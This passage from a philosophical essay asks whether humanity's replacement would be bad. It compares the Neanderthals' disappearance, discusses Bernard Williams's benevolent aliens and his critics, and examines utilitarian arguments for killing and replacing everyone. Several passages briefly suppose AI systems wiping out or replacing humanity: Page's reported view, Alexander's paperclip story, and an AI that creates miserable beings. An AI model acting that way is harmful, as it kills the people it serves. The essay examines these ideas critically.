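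We don't know whether Neanderthals could have created an advanced civilisation. *Neanderthal dilemmas* says there is no evidence that they could, but at the time there was little evidence that *Homo sapiens* could either. A Neanderthal civilisation might have been strange to us. Khan describes the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak's view that Neanderthals made each tool to an individual design, while our ancestors made standard ones. Slimak also thinks that in our eagerness to stop treating Neanderthals as brutes, we have turned them into copies of ourselves. The same problem arose with the hypothetical otters, which are easy to imagine as humans with whiskers. If Slimak is right, the world lost a kind of mind that nothing has replaced. Few people miss it, perhaps because they can't imagine what it was like.

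### Why hindsight is a poor judge

There is another reason to distrust premise 1. Everyone who looks back on the end of the Neanderthals owes their existence to it.

Adams (2006) points out that his parents would probably never have met without the First World War. Wars and plagues change who meets whom and when they conceive, so the further back an evil lies, the more likely it is that we would not exist without it. Adams adds that Darwinians must think every human generation owes its existence to such evils. The replacement of the Neanderthals determined who lived where across an entire continent for 40,000 years, so none of us would exist if it had gone differently.

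It is reasonable to be glad that we exist, but our gladness can't show that our world is better than a Neanderthal world would have been. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to have a happy and celebrated life. Adams thinks that even if she would have been happier still with sight and hearing, she had no reason, for her own sake, to wish for that other life, because it would have contained almost none of the friendships and projects she cared about. We have the same sort of reason, he says, to be glad that we exist rather than better and happier people. So we would be glad that our ancestors won even if a Neanderthal world would have been much better.

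*Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), which summarises Wallace's 2013 book, explains how the attachment spreads backwards, a process he calls the affirmation dynamic. Wallace defines all-in regret as a preference that something had been otherwise, strong enough that you would have changed it if you could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and you can't have both about the same thing. If a father loves his daughter and would not, on balance, prefer a world without her, he affirms her existence. She could exist only if certain people had met, and they could meet only if *Homo sapiens* had settled Europe. The affirmation dynamic therefore commits him to affirming what happened to the Neanderthals, however it happened.

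But Wallace doesn't think that being unable to regret something justifies it. In one of his examples, a girl has a baby when she is far too young to look after it. She loves the child and can't regret having her, but the decision was still a mistake. Similarly, the father can't wish that the Neanderthals had held the pass, but it doesn't follow that his ancestors had any right to take the land, or that the world is better because they did.

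Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, found this last extension extravagant. He doubted that someone who was conceived only because Hitler came to power must affirm the Holocaust, and suggested a statute of limitations on how far back our affirmations reach. If Nagel is right, the father is free to regret the end of the Neanderthals.

He may well do so. Plenty of people say it's a pity the Neanderthals died out, and an essay in UnHerd on whether to bring them back suggests that, if their extinction was our fault, reviving them might count as making amends. Few of these people have noticed that they would never have been born if the Neanderthals had survived. So we can love our children and still feel sorry about the Neanderthals. But that love makes it hard to prefer, all things considered, that the Neanderthals had won, and that is the preference that would count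 against premise 1.

A successful replacement also leaves no victims alive to complain. Nagel explains that Wallace treats the young mother differently from the painter Gauguin, who in Williams's example deserts his family to work in the South Seas. Wallace thinks Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent, because the wife and children he wronged still have a complaint against him. The young mother needn't be, because the only person with a complaint is her daughter, who is glad to be alive. A successful replacement is more like the mother's case than Gauguin's, because the Neanderthals who lost their land are dead and those who might have lived today don't exist.

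Almost any successors would be content with the replacement that produced them, even if they were worse than the beings they replaced. If a cruel and incurious species took over from us, its members would love their young, owe their existence to our disappearance and see little to regret. Their contentment would hardly be evidence that the replacement was good.

Premise 1 might still be true, but we need to test it with a case that doesn't involve us. Suppose one intelligent species gradually displaced another on a distant planet, neither connected to Earth. Most people would want to know how many of each there were, how they lived and how the first species disappeared. If the second did at least as well as the first would have, some people would still feel sorry about the first, but probably not many would call the outcome a disaster. That reaction supports premise 1 better than anything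 we feel about our own ancestors.

### Would our replacement be similar?

Premise 2 is easy for a welfarist, since the successors' lives are at least as good as ours. Other people may see differences.

We would leave much more work unfinished than the Neanderthals did. As far as anyone knows, no Neanderthal was working on a theory of physics that she expected her descendants to complete. Someone who thinks unfinished work gives humanity a special reason to continue could accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. But this difference can also favour our replacement. Most of what the Neanderthals knew about their world died with them, though their neighbours may have picked up some of it. Our successors could read our books and continue our work in physics. If they did, less would be lost when we disappeared than when the Neanderthals did.

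The last humans would also know what was happening and read about it every day, whereas the last Neanderthals, according to Live Science, probably never realised that they were among the last of their kind. Knowing could make the end sadder, but mostly by making it worse to live through, which is outside the scope of the argument.

People who believe that humanity is valuable in itself have to decide whether the Neanderthals were too. If they were, their disappearance was a loss, and premise 1 holds only if something outweighed that loss. If they weren't, these people have to say what humans have that Neanderthals lacked, and "being *Homo sapiens*" isn't much of an answer. The parity argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that our replacement would be a disaster, and accepts premise 2, should conclude that the Neanderthals' replacement was a disaster too and that we have been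 too comfortable to notice. Which way to run the argument depends on which verdict we should trust more. Hindsight makes our verdict about the Neanderthals less reliable, but our verdict about ourselves may be no better if it only reflects status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things just because it is current.

### Descendants and relatives

The most important difference may be that the Neanderthals have descendants, including most people alive today. If some of the band at the pass let the strangers through and later had children with them, their grandchildren would have looked a little less like them, but they would not have been replaced in any sense they would have recognised.

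If dilution fully explained the Neanderthals' disappearance, there would have been no last Neanderthal, just as there was no last speaker of Latin. The case would then resemble Levy's, in which humanity interbreeds with spacefaring aliens, an outcome he far preferred to an asteroid. Our lack of regret would show that people don't much mind when one population merges into another, but we could learn little from it about successors not descended from us, such as aliens or most machines. If instead the Neanderthals mostly died out, and only a few had children with the newcomers, the case gives the parity argument a better example of one species replacing another, but it also involves more deaths to set aside.

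If the 2% of DNA inherited from Neanderthals is a comfort, it is probably because people like the idea of parents bringing up children they love, who remember them and pass on some of what they taught. The DNA itself can't be what matters, because if machines replaced us and kept a copy of the human genome in storage, hardly anyone would feel that we had survived. The relationship between parent and child doesn't depend on shared DNA, or follow from it, so successors with none of our DNA could have that relationship to us if we brought them up. Genetic evidence can show that Neanderthals had children with modern humans, but not whether the parents stayed together or which side's stories the children heard.

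The Neanderthals may themselves have been human. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* notes that some scientists prefer the term "assimilation" to "extinction", and *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* cites a recent review that rejects as outdated a sharp division between Neanderthals and modern humans. If "human" covers both, then humans replaced other humans, and human survival was never at stake. The parity argument would then fail at premise 2, because our own replacement would leave no humans. If "human" means *Homo sapiens*, as it does in the definition of species-neutrality, the Neanderthals were another species and the argument can proceed. The UnHerd essay takes the second view, describing Neanderthals as people who are not human.

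Whichever meaning we choose, we can test what people want to survive. Suppose that a laboratory revives the Neanderthals and they grow into a nation of ten million. A century later, a virus kills every *Homo sapiens* but spares them. They grieve for us, keep our libraries open and live about as well as we did. Now suppose that the survivors are instead ten million equally happy machines, who also grieve and keep the libraries open. Someone who cares specifically about *Homo sapiens* should find the two outcomes equally bad in that respect. Many people would probably prefer the Neanderthals. If they still do when they are certain that the machines are conscious, they want something to survive that is broader than our species but narrower than happy, intelligent life. It might be bodies like ours, families, or descent from a common ancestor who lived half a million years ago.

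## Benevolent aliens: Bernard Williams's argument and its critics

Adams said that he would think none the worse of himself for preferring the human race to a more excellent species. Many philosophers would be somewhat critical of him for this, because they regard a preference for one's own species as a prejudice. They call it speciesism because they think it resembles racism and sexism. Bernard Williams defended the preference in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death. The benevolent aliens who want humanity gone appear only at the end of the lecture, which is hard to understand without the argument before it.

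### Important to whom?

Williams begins with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that human beings had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch and his followers thought humans were highly important because they were splendid. Luther thought humans were wretched but that God cared a great deal about their wretchedness. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell kept the same assumption when he wrote about tiny humans in a vast and pitiless universe, but put their importance close to zero.

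Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view, so human beings can't do well or badly from it. Someone who despairs because human history has no cosmic significance mistakes the absence of a cosmic standard for a failure to meet one. Human lives can still matter from a human point of view, which is the one humans have when they ask whether their lives matter.

This gives Williams a quick answer to people who say that anyone who favours humans must believe humans are more important than other animals, full stop. We need only believe that humans are more important to us, just as a man can treasure his grandfather's watch without thinking it better than other people's watches.

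### "It's a human being"

A critic can accept all this and still ask for a reason to favor humans. "Because he's white" is no reason to give somebody a job, and "because she's human" seems to be the same kind of claim about a larger group.

Williams replies that racists and sexists have rarely relied on such remarks. At first they discriminated without defending themselves. Later, when they had to answer to other people, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false and helped sustain the system, but they were at least the right kind of claim to count as reasons. By contrast, people openly say "It's a human being" and act on it without backing it up. If they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send fire engines without first asking what the people inside can do.

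We could try to defend our preference for humans by pointing to language, science and literature. Williams doubts that these explain what we do. He asks what they have to do with eating other animals but not people, and whether anyone who uses insecticide must believe that human flourishing is simply better than insect flourishing. Insects are an evolutionary marvel too. People who say that culture is simply better, and not just better to us, have returned to the cosmic point of view. If they mean only that it is better to us, they have restated the preference they were trying to defend.

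He makes the same reply to Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*. Singer thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because humans are usually persons, beings aware of themselves as existing over time. On this view, we should judge each individual by its abilities, so an alien could be a person while a newborn baby is not. Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. If the answer is that we care about self-awareness, he replies that we care about human beings too.

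### The visitors

Williams thinks the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue with us. He imagines several kinds of aliens who could.

The first aliens Williams imagines want to eat us. Robert Nozick had used such visitors to argue for vegetarianism. If we may eat animals because we are cleverer than they are, then visitors who are cleverer than us by the same margin may eat us. Williams replies that this objects to only one argument for eating meat, and he isn't sure that it works. Meat-eaters may care how much an animal understands, rather than how much less it understands than they do. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat anything that can follow a conversation can object to being eaten by cleverer aliens. Williams also thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that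 attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. The hostile aliens of the film *Independence Day* are an easy case for the same reason, since self-defence would explain why we fought them.

Williams's second aliens are kind but disgusting. Their faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want only to live in fairly close contact with us. Philosophers may remind us that kindness matters morally and ugliness doesn't, but Williams also supposes that the aliens want, without aggression, to make the rest of the world more disgusting, and that we never get used to it. He doesn't say what we should do. His example suggests that two species might be unable to share a life even if both were full of goodwill. It is weaker as evidence for loyalty to our species, because a welfarist can count the disgust as unhappiness, and because people have often felt disgust at other people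 that they should have overcome.

The third group of aliens are managers who are reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking. They have had more success than we have in running peaceful societies, and have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices, along with as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. These might include national anthems, football rivalries and several religions, and nobody would mind their loss afterwards. Human beings would survive this, and may well be happier. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want us to join the managers on principle, and not merely because we couldn't beat them.

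In the fourth visit, the aliens decide that our prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never be better in this part of the universe until we are gone. This is the only visit that might end with well-meaning successors replacing us, but Williams doesn't say how the aliens would remove us or whether anybody would live on Earth afterwards.

### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expects humans to disagree about the alien managers. Collaborators want to join them, while resisters organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to a human group, such as the Basques, defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. The cases differ in that Basques can have children with their neighbours, while humans can't have children with the aliens. "Basque" is not a moral term, but Basque separatists don't need it to be one, because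 they appeal to loyalty to their own people. The resisters appeal in the same way to loyalty to their own species.

He thinks we already have this concept, and that it explains why we send the fire engines. We have never had to put it into words because no other creature we know of could be moved by loyalty to *its* species.

The comparison shows that species loyalty makes sense, but not that it is good or how much it can excuse. A Basque may refuse to give up her language, but she may not burn down her neighbour's house to protect it. Williams himself says that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. He also notices that critically minded people tend to approve of it in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones, though he doesn't ask why. This matters for his own example because he has put humans in the weaker position. Someone who sides with the resisters may only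 be siding with the weaker group, and might feel differently about species loyalty where humans are dominant and slaughter other animals.

### The closing dilemma

The collaborators can't rely on loyalties peculiar to humans, since they want us to give those up. They need arguments that humans and aliens can both accept. Some moral philosophers think that any rational beings could share all correct moral principles.

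Even if that is true, Williams says, the principles might not favour the collaborators. If the two species are too different to live together, the best they can do may be to keep their distance and agree not to attack each other. But if we and the managers have to live together, the shared principles may not protect our peculiarities, even as a matter of tolerance, and in that case the collaborators are right.

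Williams then asks why they should stop there. If our attachment to our customs has to give way, perhaps our attachment to our own existence does too. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. A human attachment should guide us only if principles that any rational being could share justify it. Otherwise it is a prejudice.
2. Wanting humans to continue because they are human is an attachment of this kind.
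3. Wise and benevolent aliens might conclude from the shared principles that they should remove us.
4. If they did, anyone who accepts premise 1 would have to side with them, or else suspect her own reluctance of being a prejudice.
5. But we may side with humanity.
6. So premise 1 is false, and some loyalty to humanity may guide us without support from shared principles.

Williams offers premise 3 only as a possibility, and he never states premise 5. He asks "Which side are you on?" and leaves readers to answer. But he warns that people who try to justify every human trait to some higher authority will either deceive themselves into thinking they have succeeded or end up hating humanity.

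If the argument is sound, it shows that a human being may take humanity's side out of loyalty, but not that human lives are worth more than alien ones. Williams couldn't consistently say that they are worth more absolutely, since he denies that there is any point of view from which that could be true. An alien could also be as loyal to her species as we are to ours. And people can stay loyal to their own side while admitting that the other side would do more good. For example, a villager can fight a reservoir that would flood her valley while granting that people in the city need the water more than the villagers need their forty houses.

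So someone who accepts species-neutrality, which ranks outcomes from no particular person's standpoint, can also accept Williams's conclusion. If Williams thinks outcomes can't be ranked this way, he should say that the aliens' future is not better than ours, worse than ours or equal to ours in that sense. That would not show that the universe would be worse without us.

Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, says that critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his criticisms of moral theory. Reading it as a claim about moral status would be one way to misunderstand it. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, argues that belonging to the human species doesn't give anyone a higher moral status than any animal has. Williams could agree, because he says only that humans matter more to us.

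### Impartiality without a cosmic point of view

Few people would accept premise 1 if it required the universe to have opinions, but Singer thinks impartial ethics doesn't require this. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, he uses Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for something humans can do, which is to care equally about the welfare of every sentient being. The philosopher Ned Hettinger makes a similar point in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*. He says other people can judge from a human point of view that humans don't matter more, just as Williams judges from that point of view that they do.

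Williams also argued against this kind of impartiality. Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams thinks that doing this even for a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on the experience would annihilate the planet.

Singer replied in *Peter Singer Under Fire*, a 2009 collection of exchanges with his critics. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied a year later in a chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?". Both object that Williams leaves out happiness. An observer who took in all the pleasure as well as all the suffering would want to annihilate the planet only if life were bad on balance.

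In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes both replies and defends Williams. He thinks any observer remotely like us would be too tormented for the pleasures to be much consolation. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha says he would not create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death.

Singer and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument. A hospital manager can work out which ward most needs nurses without feeling every patient's pain, and would probably do it worse if she felt it. Alyosha's refusal may also have more to do with using a child as a means than with the amount of suffering.

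But part of Williams's challenge survives. Savulescu holds that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we care about. Williams denied that there are reasons like this. He thought people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates them, including their loyalties and habits of feeling. Grau points out that even if Savulescu is right about reasons, there could be a reason of the same sort to care about humanity. So premise 1 needs more support than the observation that people can't justify their loyalty by anything deeper, because they may not be able to justify impartial concern that way either.

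### The comparison with racism

Savulescu denies that favouring humans differs deeply from favouring one's own race. He argues that racists happen to have invented bad reasons for their preference, but could drop them and treat race exactly as Williams treats humanity. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work. Williams himself says that the human prejudice could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

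This is fair to Williams but leaves him with a weak argument. A racist who stops saying that his neighbours are stupid, and says only that they aren't his kind, is no better than before. We need to know which group loyalties are acceptable, a question Hettinger raises in notes for students.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, try to answer this. Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other. You may save your brother, even though you would normally have to save the larger number. But you may not leave two people to drown in order to save one because that person is of your own race. They conclude that partiality is justified only if it rests on a valuable attachment. They suggest that partiality for humanity could rest on the history in which humans, and only humans, together developed the abilities that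 separate them from other animals.

A shared history may not be enough to justify partiality for humanity, since aristocrats share one too. Pugh and colleagues call their account a sketch and admit that if it fails, this partiality may be no better than racism or sexism.

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, judges species loyalty by its effects and thinks it does far more harm than good. It benefits a relatively small number of humans with severe cognitive disabilities, who receive care that animals with similar abilities don't. But it tends to make people less sensitive to animals, and so helps to sustain factory farming and other practices that cause enormous suffering. McMahan compares it to nationalism, which can move compatriots to do all they owe one another and more, but often draws its strength from contrasts between nations.

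Williams grants that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals. People can care about humanity's survival without being indifferent to pigs. A vegetarian could join those resisting the aliens, and the harms McMahan lists would not give her a reason to leave.

### Which humans?

According to Grau, Savulescu says at least six times that species membership is arbitrary, because it is only a matter of who can interbreed with whom, or of chromosomes, and neither seems to matter morally. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the population is based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he infers that species isn't what we care about.

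Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, and not the biologist's concept. Grau thinks we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, so Savulescu's example shows only that the scientific classification has no moral importance. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

This seems right as a description of how people would react, but it changes what the resisters are defending. Suppose the carbon-based half of the population died out and the silicon-based half carried on. By Grau's standard, humanity would have survived, even though *Homo sapiens* had not. The reply answers the charge that loyalty is arbitrary by making it loyalty to something broader than a species. Such loyalty could extend to successors who had lived among us and shared our customs, whatever their bodies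 were made of, but it would not extend to aliens who had just arrived.

### How much loyalty can justify

Williams used the burning building to show that we respond to human beings as such. Savulescu asks us to imagine that everyone inside is permanently unconscious. He thinks we would feel much less need to send every available fire engine, and infers that we were responding to persons in the original case.

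Pugh and colleagues add two cases. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who has all the abilities of a person. They think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is also a person, and they think it plausible that you may save the human. Being human therefore seems to matter, but less than being a person, and only when both beings are persons.

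They conclude that partiality for humanity gives us weak reasons, which apply only after we have met our duties to persons of every species. McMahan, whom they quote, doubts that species membership matters at all, and says that at most it could justify doing "marginally more" for humans. A resister with only this much loyalty could prefer a human future to an alien one of the same quality, but she couldn't appeal to that loyalty if humanity's survival meant serious injustice to other persons.

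Grau thinks that our habits show a stronger attachment. For example, we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse is not a person. But people might refuse out of respect for the persons the dead once were, so the example doesn't settle how much humanity matters. Grau argues only that being human can be morally relevant, and he allows that a non-human could have a moral status as high as ours or higher.

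### Choosing a side

According to premise 4, anyone who accepts only shared principles would have to join the aliens or distrust her own reluctance. Savulescu tries to avoid this by separating morality from self-interest. Morality can require people to die for their country, but they may still have most reason to desert. In the same way, humans could have good reason to fight the aliens even if morality favoured the aliens' plan.

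Grau objects that this appeal to self-interest changes the subject, since Williams asked whether a universal moralist could justify resistance *morally*. Self-interest also gives people a reason to protect themselves rather than humanity. A childless woman of ninety may have little to gain from humanity's survival, but the resisters want her to join them too. Savulescu himself allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

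Savulescu also says little about the alien managers. Grau notes that Savulescu treats them as though they would remove only speciesism, whereas in Williams's example they would remove whatever in our culture they found destabilising.

A better reply for a universal moralist is to challenge premise 3. Principles that every rational being could share don't have to be utilitarian. If they include a rule against killing innocent people for the greater good, then it would be wrong for the aliens to kill us however much the universe would gain, and we can resist without appealing to our species. But such a rule would not by itself forbid removing us without killing anyone. Because Williams doesn't describe the removal, we can't tell how much of his case the rule covers.

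Singer answers Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He is willing to accept premises 1 to 4 and deny premise 5. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded, well-informed and far-sighted judge would find that removing humanity was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe.

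This is closer to Williams's view than it sounds. According to The New York Review of Books, Singer usually holds that morality tells us what is right, but that what we have most reason to do depends on what we care about. For example, he thinks people ought to give their money to the poor, but says that reason doesn't require them to. On Singer's view, a resister could therefore be acting wrongly without being irrational, and Williams would add that she need not be acting wrongly either.

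Williams takes a moral theory's conclusion that we should help to remove humanity as a sign that something has gone wrong with the theory. Singer thinks the theory might require this of us, and that accepting it would take courage. Grau finds Singer's candour refreshing, and doubts that anyone will resolve the dispute. He attributes it to different sensibilities about how much authority a moral theory should have over what we already believe.

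We can test whether sympathy for the resisters is merely a bias towards humans by reversing the roles. Suppose humans are the wise visitors, and we find a planet whose inhabitants are cruel to everyone within reach and can't be reformed. We conclude, reluctantly and correctly, that this part of the galaxy will never be at peace while they exist. One of them, who has never hurt anybody, joins us. Her sister, equally blameless, stays to defend her people. Singer would have to say that the sister does wrong. Many of us would hesitate to say so, and would think no better of her if she felt nothing for her own kind. That hesitation can't be a prejudice in favour of *Homo sapiens*, because the humans are on the other side. But we could respect the sister and still believe that the galaxy would be better off if she lost.

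## Separating the killing from the replacing

People may respect the sister who stays to defend her planet simply because someone is coming to get rid of her. Hardly anyone blames a person for fighting back, whatever she feels about her species. Many of the replacements that alarm people begin with a massacre, so people who object to being replaced may really be objecting to the killing.

### The alien fleet

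A well-known quarrel about artificial intelligence mixes killing with replacing. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Business Insider's account of this in his essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, while suing the AI company OpenAI, and said that OpenAI exists because of the insult (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*).

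This is Musk's account, given in support of a lawsuit that a jury rejected in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But if he remembers it correctly, he asked Page about humans being wiped out. Someone could be horrified by that without minding who replaces humanity.

Alexander first thought the gap in values between the two sides was unbridgeable, but then found he could take either side, depending on the story. In his optimistic story, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy and have art, philosophy, political squabbles and fond memories of humans, who stay on Earth or gradually die out. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including all records of human history, into paperclips. The stories differ both in whether anything valuable continues and in whether anyone gets killed, so we can't tell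 from a preference for the optimistic one which difference matters.

Alexander then supposes that the machines are conscious, separate individuals who care about art and philosophy. He still feels some resistance, and explains it with a case in which scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours. He asks whether we should stop them if we could do so with a microbe or a computer virus, and bets that even Page would side with the humans.

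Alexander answers the charge of speciesism by asking whether a Native American would be racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. He thinks that would be a very strange use of the word. He argues that the fleet would violate people's rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force.

The comparison with the colonists is good because they were human. Suppose we learn that the fleet's crew are also *Homo sapiens*, descended from people taken from Earth 20,000 years ago. Humanity would then survive the invasion, but I doubt anyone would stop work on the computer virus. So the wish to resist the fleet doesn't depend on human survival being at stake.

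Our verdict could still depend on loyalty to a smaller group, such as the people of Earth. Williams would probably find that natural, since he compared species loyalty to the loyalty of the Basques. But a bystander on a third planet, with no ties to either side, could also see that the fleet was about to murder and rob people. Rights explain both her verdict and ours, whereas loyalty doesn't explain hers.

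Alexander also says that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". This is a different argument because it questions whether the aliens are good successors. It applies to the crew, but not necessarily to their great-grandchildren, who may be gentle and horrified by what the fleet did. Their lives could be as good as ours would have been, but the fleet still had no right to come.

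If rights explain the verdict, they limit what it can show about replacement, because they determine what the aliens may do but leave open which outcome is better. Rights also belong to individuals. A fleet that kills eight billion people violates eight billion rights to life, but nobody's right to life includes a right that the species continue. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of deaths spread over several centuries therefore needs a reason beyond those rights.

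People can also waive their rights. If every human freely agreed to make way for the aliens, that would remove objections based on rights, but not those based on the value of humanity. A majority couldn't agree on behalf of a woman who refused, at least if she would be killed as a result. It is less clear what she could demand if everyone else merely stopped having children.

### Killing everyone for a better total

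Utilitarians can't appeal to rights so directly. On the traditional utilitarian view, an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much total well-being, positive minus negative, as any other available act. By that standard, the fleet seems justified if the aliens are happy enough.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) develops this objection in response to an older one. Negative utilitarians think we should minimise suffering and nothing else. Since 1955, critics have objected that this theory implies that we should kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Many of these critics are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, which Knutsson replies is at least as vulnerable. He quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who described a "Replacement Argument" in 1984. According to this argument, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now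 alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived.

In the case that Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future sum of well-being would be greater, but possibly only slightly. Suboptimal Paradise is the same except that the victims already live in a world without suffering. The objection to traditional utilitarianism then goes as follows:

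1. An act is right if and only if it results in at least as great a sum of well-being as any alternative.
2. In some possible situation, killing and replacing everyone would result in a greater sum than any alternative.
3. So it would be right to kill and replace everyone in that situation.
4. But it would be wrong.
5. So premise 1 is false.

Utilitarians count the deaths as a loss. Suppose eight billion people each have 40 years left, and a year of their lives is worth 10 units. Killing them destroys 3,200 billion units. But if eight billion successors live for the same 40 years at 11 units a year, they enjoy 3,520 billion. Leaving later generations aside, killing and replacing them produces a net gain of 320 billion units. The objection is that other people's happiness cannot make up for the victims' loss.

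This argument has very little to do with species, since the successors in Jamieson's version are people too. It doesn't depend on welfarism either. Knutsson points out that someone who also values beauty, and thinks one ought to maximise value, would have to approve of killing everyone for the sake of a happier and more beautiful world. A person can oppose the swap and still rank the resulting world higher, as with the Smiths and their house by the sea.

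### Three utilitarian replies

Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would almost never be best in practice, because the attempt might fail or provoke a war. Knutsson notes that an AI built to replace us with happy beings might create vast numbers of miserable ones instead. He also thinks that both utilitarians and negative utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who have other values.

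The reply that the attempt might fail works well against slight improvements but poorly against large ones. Suppose the successors' future would be worth *k* times as much as ours, and the attempt has a probability *p* of leaving the world empty and worth nothing. Then replacing us has the higher expected value only if (1 − *p*)*k* is greater than 1, or *p* is less than 1 − 1/*k*. If the successors' future is 1% better, the killer has to be more than 99% sure of success. If it is twice as good, the chance of failure only has to be below 50%, and if it is ten times as good, below 90%.

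It also gives the wrong reason. Most people who object to killing everyone don't think the killer's only mistake was accepting bad odds.

Some utilitarians add that we should not calculate in such cases. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people generally act better if they train themselves to follow firm moral rules, including a rule against killing. Knutsson replies, correctly it seems, that utilitarianism would still call the killing right whenever it had the best outcome. He also suggests that it might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone when the stakes are high enough. This is less convincing, because a ruler with that attitude would be extremely dangerous whenever she miscalculated.

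A utilitarian can say that we shouldn't trust our reaction to Suboptimal Earth because we can't grasp such large numbers of beings or such extraordinary happiness. Knutsson (2017) replies, in an appendix he cut from the published article, that we could assume fewer beings with ordinary human well-being, and the theory would still approve of the killing in some of these cases. He is right that this removes the problem. If someone killed the 300 inhabitants of an isolated village so that 300 slightly happier people could live there, we would understand the numbers and still be appalled.

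But people may also not fully accept the details of the case. When told that the replacement is certain to work, they may react as they would to a real person who claimed to be certain. This gives utilitarians some reason to distrust premise 4. The reason would be stronger if our confidence in the premise fell as the case became easier to believe, but I don't think it does.

A utilitarian can deny premise 4 and accept the conclusion. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, if there are no bad side effects. He thinks our reluctance comes from an evolved aversion to using physical force on people, which has no moral importance in itself. He has also written hopefully about "blissful robots" taking our place in the universe. But Knutsson says that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never written in favour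 of killing people to make room for them. Tännsjö talks about stepping down, which suggests a peaceful handover.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* goes further in defence of replacement by attacking Cohen's view that we should keep valuable things even when we could have better ones. If the loss of a valuable thing counts only once, as −1,000 units, the post argues, you should replace your child with one who would be 1,500 units happier. Suppose instead that the loss counts for as long as the thing would have lasted, and that a person who would live forever is replaced by a succession of people who live for a century each, every one happier than the last. Each replacement would then make things worse, even though the succession eventually leads to what looks like utopia.

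One reader replied that conservatives can be moderate by counting the loss once and accepting that a large enough improvement would justify replacement, but a marginal one would not. That seems a good answer. But even if the blog post were right about Cohen, that would not make it permissible to kill anyone. Cohen's view also applies when something valuable disappears without anybody being wronged, so one can reject it and still oppose murder.

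Knutsson thinks that killing people to create more happiness is harder to defend than killing to prevent something bad, as when a police officer shoots an attacker. If he is right, Williams's aliens, who want to remove us because we make trouble for everybody else, have a better excuse than Alexander's fleet, which only wants our resources. That excuse may still not be good enough, since most of the people the aliens would remove are not attacking anyone.

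### Can utilitarians treat people as irreplaceable?

Other philosophers try to change utilitarianism so that it no longer treats people as interchangeable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell (2015) defends a version called token-pluralistic utilitarianism against the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for value. On this view, each person's welfare is a separate good, so a gain to one person can outweigh another's loss without cancelling it. This explains why we should regret the victims' deaths, but it doesn't by itself explain why we shouldn't kill them.

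*Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (Chappell 2022) goes further and rejects the equal treatment of saving and creating lives. On this view, we have reasons to help existing people for their own sake, as well as impersonal reasons to make the world better, but only weak impersonal reasons to create new people. Slightly happier successors would therefore not be enough to justify killing us. But Chappell also thinks that a huge number of weak reasons can add up to an overwhelmingly strong one. So enough happy successors could still outweigh eight billion deaths, unless something like a right to life rules out adding up reasons this way.

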